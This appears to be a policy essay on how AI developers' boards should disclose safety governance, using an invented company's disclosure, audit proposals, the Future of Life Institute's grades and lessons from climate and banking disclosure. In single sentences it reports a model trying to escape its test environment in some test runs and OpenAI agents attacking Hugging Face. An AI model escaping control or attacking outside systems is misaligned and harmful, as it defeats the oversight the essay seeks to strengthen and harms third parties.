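### An invented disclosure in two versions

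Larkfield AI is an invented company, and so are all the figures in this example. An empty version of its disclosure for 2027 might read:

> Safety is at the heart of everything we do. Our board takes its responsibility for AI risk seriously and receives regular updates from senior management. A dedicated committee of experienced directors supports the board in this work. We collaborate with leading outside experts and continually strengthen our robust governance processes.

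A reader can infer that Larkfield has a committee and that somebody has briefed the board. The paragraph would be true if the committee had met once for ten minutes, and no employee could show that it was false. An informative version might read:

> The board's safety committee has four directors. None has worked for Larkfield, and two have led AI research teams. The committee met nine times in 2027, and at five meetings it heard from our internal auditor or an outside assessor with no executive present. We need its approval to start our largest training runs, to let staff use a model that has crossed a danger threshold, and to release such a model. We made twelve requests. The committee approved seven unchanged, approved four after requiring changes, and refused one, a release for which we had finished only 60% of the planned tests. It approved that release 74 days later, on a new request.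 One director voted against two of the approvals. We granted six exceptions to our safety policy, the longest for 21 days, and one lasted eight days longer than it should have. We had one serious incident, and the committee learned of it after three days, although our policy requires us to report within one day. A fifth of executives' bonuses depends on safety, and because of the late report we paid 85% of that part.

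A reader can infer that the committee has real power, because it refused or changed five of twelve requests. Larkfield's internal reporting is slower than its own rule allows, and nobody was tracking when exceptions ended. The late report cut executives' bonuses by 3% (15% of a fifth), which is probably too little to change anyone's behaviour. Former employees and outside assessors could contradict many of these statements, and an auditor could compare the committee's meeting dates with the release dates.

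The figures don't show whether the committee made good decisions, since it might have refused a harmless model and approved a dangerous one. A single year's count is also weak evidence of whether the committee scrutinizes requests. If it has a 10% chance of refusing or changing each request, and the outcomes are independent, it will still approve all twelve unchanged in 28% of years (0.9 to the power of 12). Five such years in a row have only about a 2 in 1,000 chance of happening, so readers should start to suspect that the committee approves requests without real scrutiny after several such years.

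### Proposals for internal audit and board committees

Somebody has to check figures like Larkfield's. A company's internal audit team checks whether its controls work, and it reports to the board so that the executives it examines can't suppress its findings. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argued that AI companies should have such a team because dangerous abilities can appear undetected and developers did not seem to follow good practice in managing risk. Internal auditors could find weak practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. The article also warned that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that an audit's value depends on whether the auditors are good enough to recognise bad practices.

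The design of such a function is the subject of work by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They distinguish three kinds of audit:

| Audit | What it examines | Cost | How quickly the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards block harmful answers | High | Quickly |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response and security | Medium | More slowly |
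| Governance | Board oversight, safety committees, release approvals and overrides | Low | Slowest |

A governance audit could supply most of the answers to the twelve questions. It needs the least specialist knowledge, so a company could start with it soon. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues reported little evidence of outside checks on developers' governance or on whether they followed their safety frameworks. Anthropic's yearly review is a step towards a governance audit.

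They may be too optimistic about how long the findings last, because they expect governance to change infrequently. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.2 by the end of April. OpenAI reorganised the people who assess catastrophic risk that summer. An annual governance audit at either company could easily have described arrangements that no longer existed.

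Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists to help with the audits. The internal head can see the most sensitive material, while the outsiders add expertise and credibility. Gomez and colleagues also suggest letting auditors inspect secret data only in a controlled room or for a limited time. Their paper compares design options without testing them, so it contains no evidence that audits have made an AI developer safer.

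Proposals for board committees are less original, because other industries already have such committees. The EU Code of Practice calls for a supervisory committee or another independent body. American rules for large banks are stricter, requiring a risk committee with an independent chair and at least one member who has experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. The committee must meet at least quarterly and keep records of its decisions. The chief risk officer must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. If this last rule applied to an AI developer, its head of safety could take bad news to the directors without the chief executive's permission.

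### How the AI Safety Index grades governance

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, already scores AI developers on governance in its index. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade nine companies from A to F in six areas. The indicators in each area had no fixed weights, and the institute averaged the experts' grades. Microsoft was not among the nine companies.

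| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Quality of whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The answers in the twelve-question table would give the same order if Microsoft were left out and Meta and Google were swapped. This is only weak confirmation, because both comparisons use many of the same documents.

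A company could create an excellent board committee and hardly change its governance grade, because three of the grade's four indicators are about whistleblowing and the fourth is about legal structure. Google DeepMind's entry on structure is a single line identifying it as a for-profit company that is part of Google, with no mention of Alphabet's committees or its founders' votes. Boards come up under safety frameworks, where the reviewers saw a side-by-side comparison of who decides, challenges, audits and oversees.

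The grades also predate some of the most important events. Anthropic's B is based on a 2025 description of its trust, written before the founders received their 50.1% of the votes. Reviewers graded OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

The institute warns that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, since companies control what they disclose and the institute can't independently verify their claims. xAI's F could mean that the company has no meaningful governance arrangements or that it hasn't described them. The grade is still useful, because a company that wants a better one can publish more. But the index partly measures disclosure, so a company might raise its grade by describing its practices better without improving them.

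The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The final decision would then rest with staff whose careers depend on those leaders, and they might soften their advice if they knew it was binding. OpenAI could instead let leaders keep this power, but report every override to the Safety and Security Committee and publish the number once a year. This would keep the advice frank and discourage overrides. Ideally, a launch would wait until the committee had considered the override.

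### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Investors can check a board's climate claims against the company's emissions. AI developers publish some numbers too, but they are much harder to interpret. Asianet Newsable reported Anthropic's disclosure that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of test runs, but a different test might have produced 0.1% or 10%. The same article reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, a total that depends on what each company counts as an incident.

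Incident counts can also reward poor monitoring. Suppose one developer has 1,000 incidents and detects 90% of them, while another has 2,000 and detects 20%. The first reports 900 and the second 400, so the more dangerous company looks safer. Companies also make mistakes in their carbon accounts, but the problem is milder there because outsiders can often estimate a steel plant's emissions from its output. They have no similar way to estimate what a model did inside a company.

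Catastrophes are too rare to be a useful measure of how careful an AI developer is, and waiting for them would be a terrible way to find out. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 10% chance. The careful developer has about a 90% chance (0.98^5) of getting through five years without a catastrophe, and the careless one has about a 59% chance (0.9^5). If a reader initially thought a company was equally likely to be either kind, five years without a catastrophe would raise the probability that it was careful only from 50% to about 60%.

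Airlines and nuclear plants have faced the same problem for decades, and they study near misses and broken procedures instead of waiting for accidents. Robinson wants AI developers to operate more like these industries. A developer could report how long serious incidents took to reach the board, how many releases went ahead with unfinished tests, and how many safety fixes were overdue. These numbers measure how well the company is run, not how dangerous its models are. But an auditor could check them, and a developer would find it hard to make them look better by monitoring less.

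Board disclosure may be more useful for AI than for climate in one respect. A company's emissions come from thousands of small decisions, few of which reach the directors, but a model is released on a particular date, so a reader can ask what the directors knew the day before. Outsiders can also test a released model, and Christiano wants them to judge developers partly by the results. They can't test models that a company uses only internally, so the board's account matters more for those.

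Climate research also gives reason for modest expectations. Although researchers can compare companies' disclosures with their emissions, they have not shown that describing a board's oversight makes a company pollute less.

### Objections to asking the questions

The TCFD's experience suggests that companies will answer with boilerplate. Asking for numbers makes this harder, but a company can still game them. It could split one long meeting into three short ones, or send the committee trivial requests for it to refuse. Even honest numbers can mislead. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, and the bank collapsed the next March after going about eight months without a chief risk officer. Questions about decisions are harder to game than questions about meetings, especially if the company briefly describes each refusal. A good standard would therefore put the tenth and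 twelfth questions ahead of the third.

Publishing votes could make boards less candid, because directors who wanted to hide a disagreement could settle it in private and vote unanimously. A company might reasonably publish the number of dissenting votes without names. Yet the US Federal Reserve manages with much more openness. It publishes who voted against each interest-rate decision on the day it is made, and full transcripts after five years. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed, is now a trustee at Anthropic and could tell its directors how this affects discussion. An AI company's directors discuss trade secrets more often than central bankers do, but a count of votes would not reveal any.

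Company lawyers will raise liability. A mistake in a published count of exceptions could lead to a lawsuit, but a count of past events is safer to publish than a claim that governance is "robust" or a promise about future reviews, because the company can check the count first. SB 53 also protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Even an accurate statement that managers granted six exceptions could help someone who sues after an accident, and addressing that risk might need a change in the law. The United States already bars people who sue over air accidents from using the official investigators' conclusions as evidence, so that investigators can write frankly. Legislators could give similar protection to published counts of exceptions, though victims' lawyers would have good reason to oppose it.

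Companies have less reason to keep these answers secret than answers about their models, and they could publish the more sensitive ones a year late. In harder cases, an outside reviewer could check a company's board disclosure. Anthropic has a similar rule for its Risk Reports. If a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information, at least one outside reviewer must judge whether the omissions were justified. The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must remove for legal reasons.

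Many supporters of oversight would prefer companies to report privately to a regulator, which can keep secrets, ask follow-up questions and hire experts. A frank report to a regulator may be worth more than a cautious public one. The EU's AI Office already receives full frameworks. But private reporting depends on the regulator acting. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings that depositors knew nothing about. Companies' voluntary commitments to tell governments are also limited. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's 2025 framework did not commit the company to notifying any outside body if a model exceeded its own limit for acceptable risk. Google DeepMind may share information with governments once a model reaches a critical level of ability and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety.

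A company could send the regulator the test results, the minutes and the reasons for each exception, and publish only the counts. If Larkfield reported one refusal to the public and the regulator's file contained three, the regulator would know the public figure was wrong.
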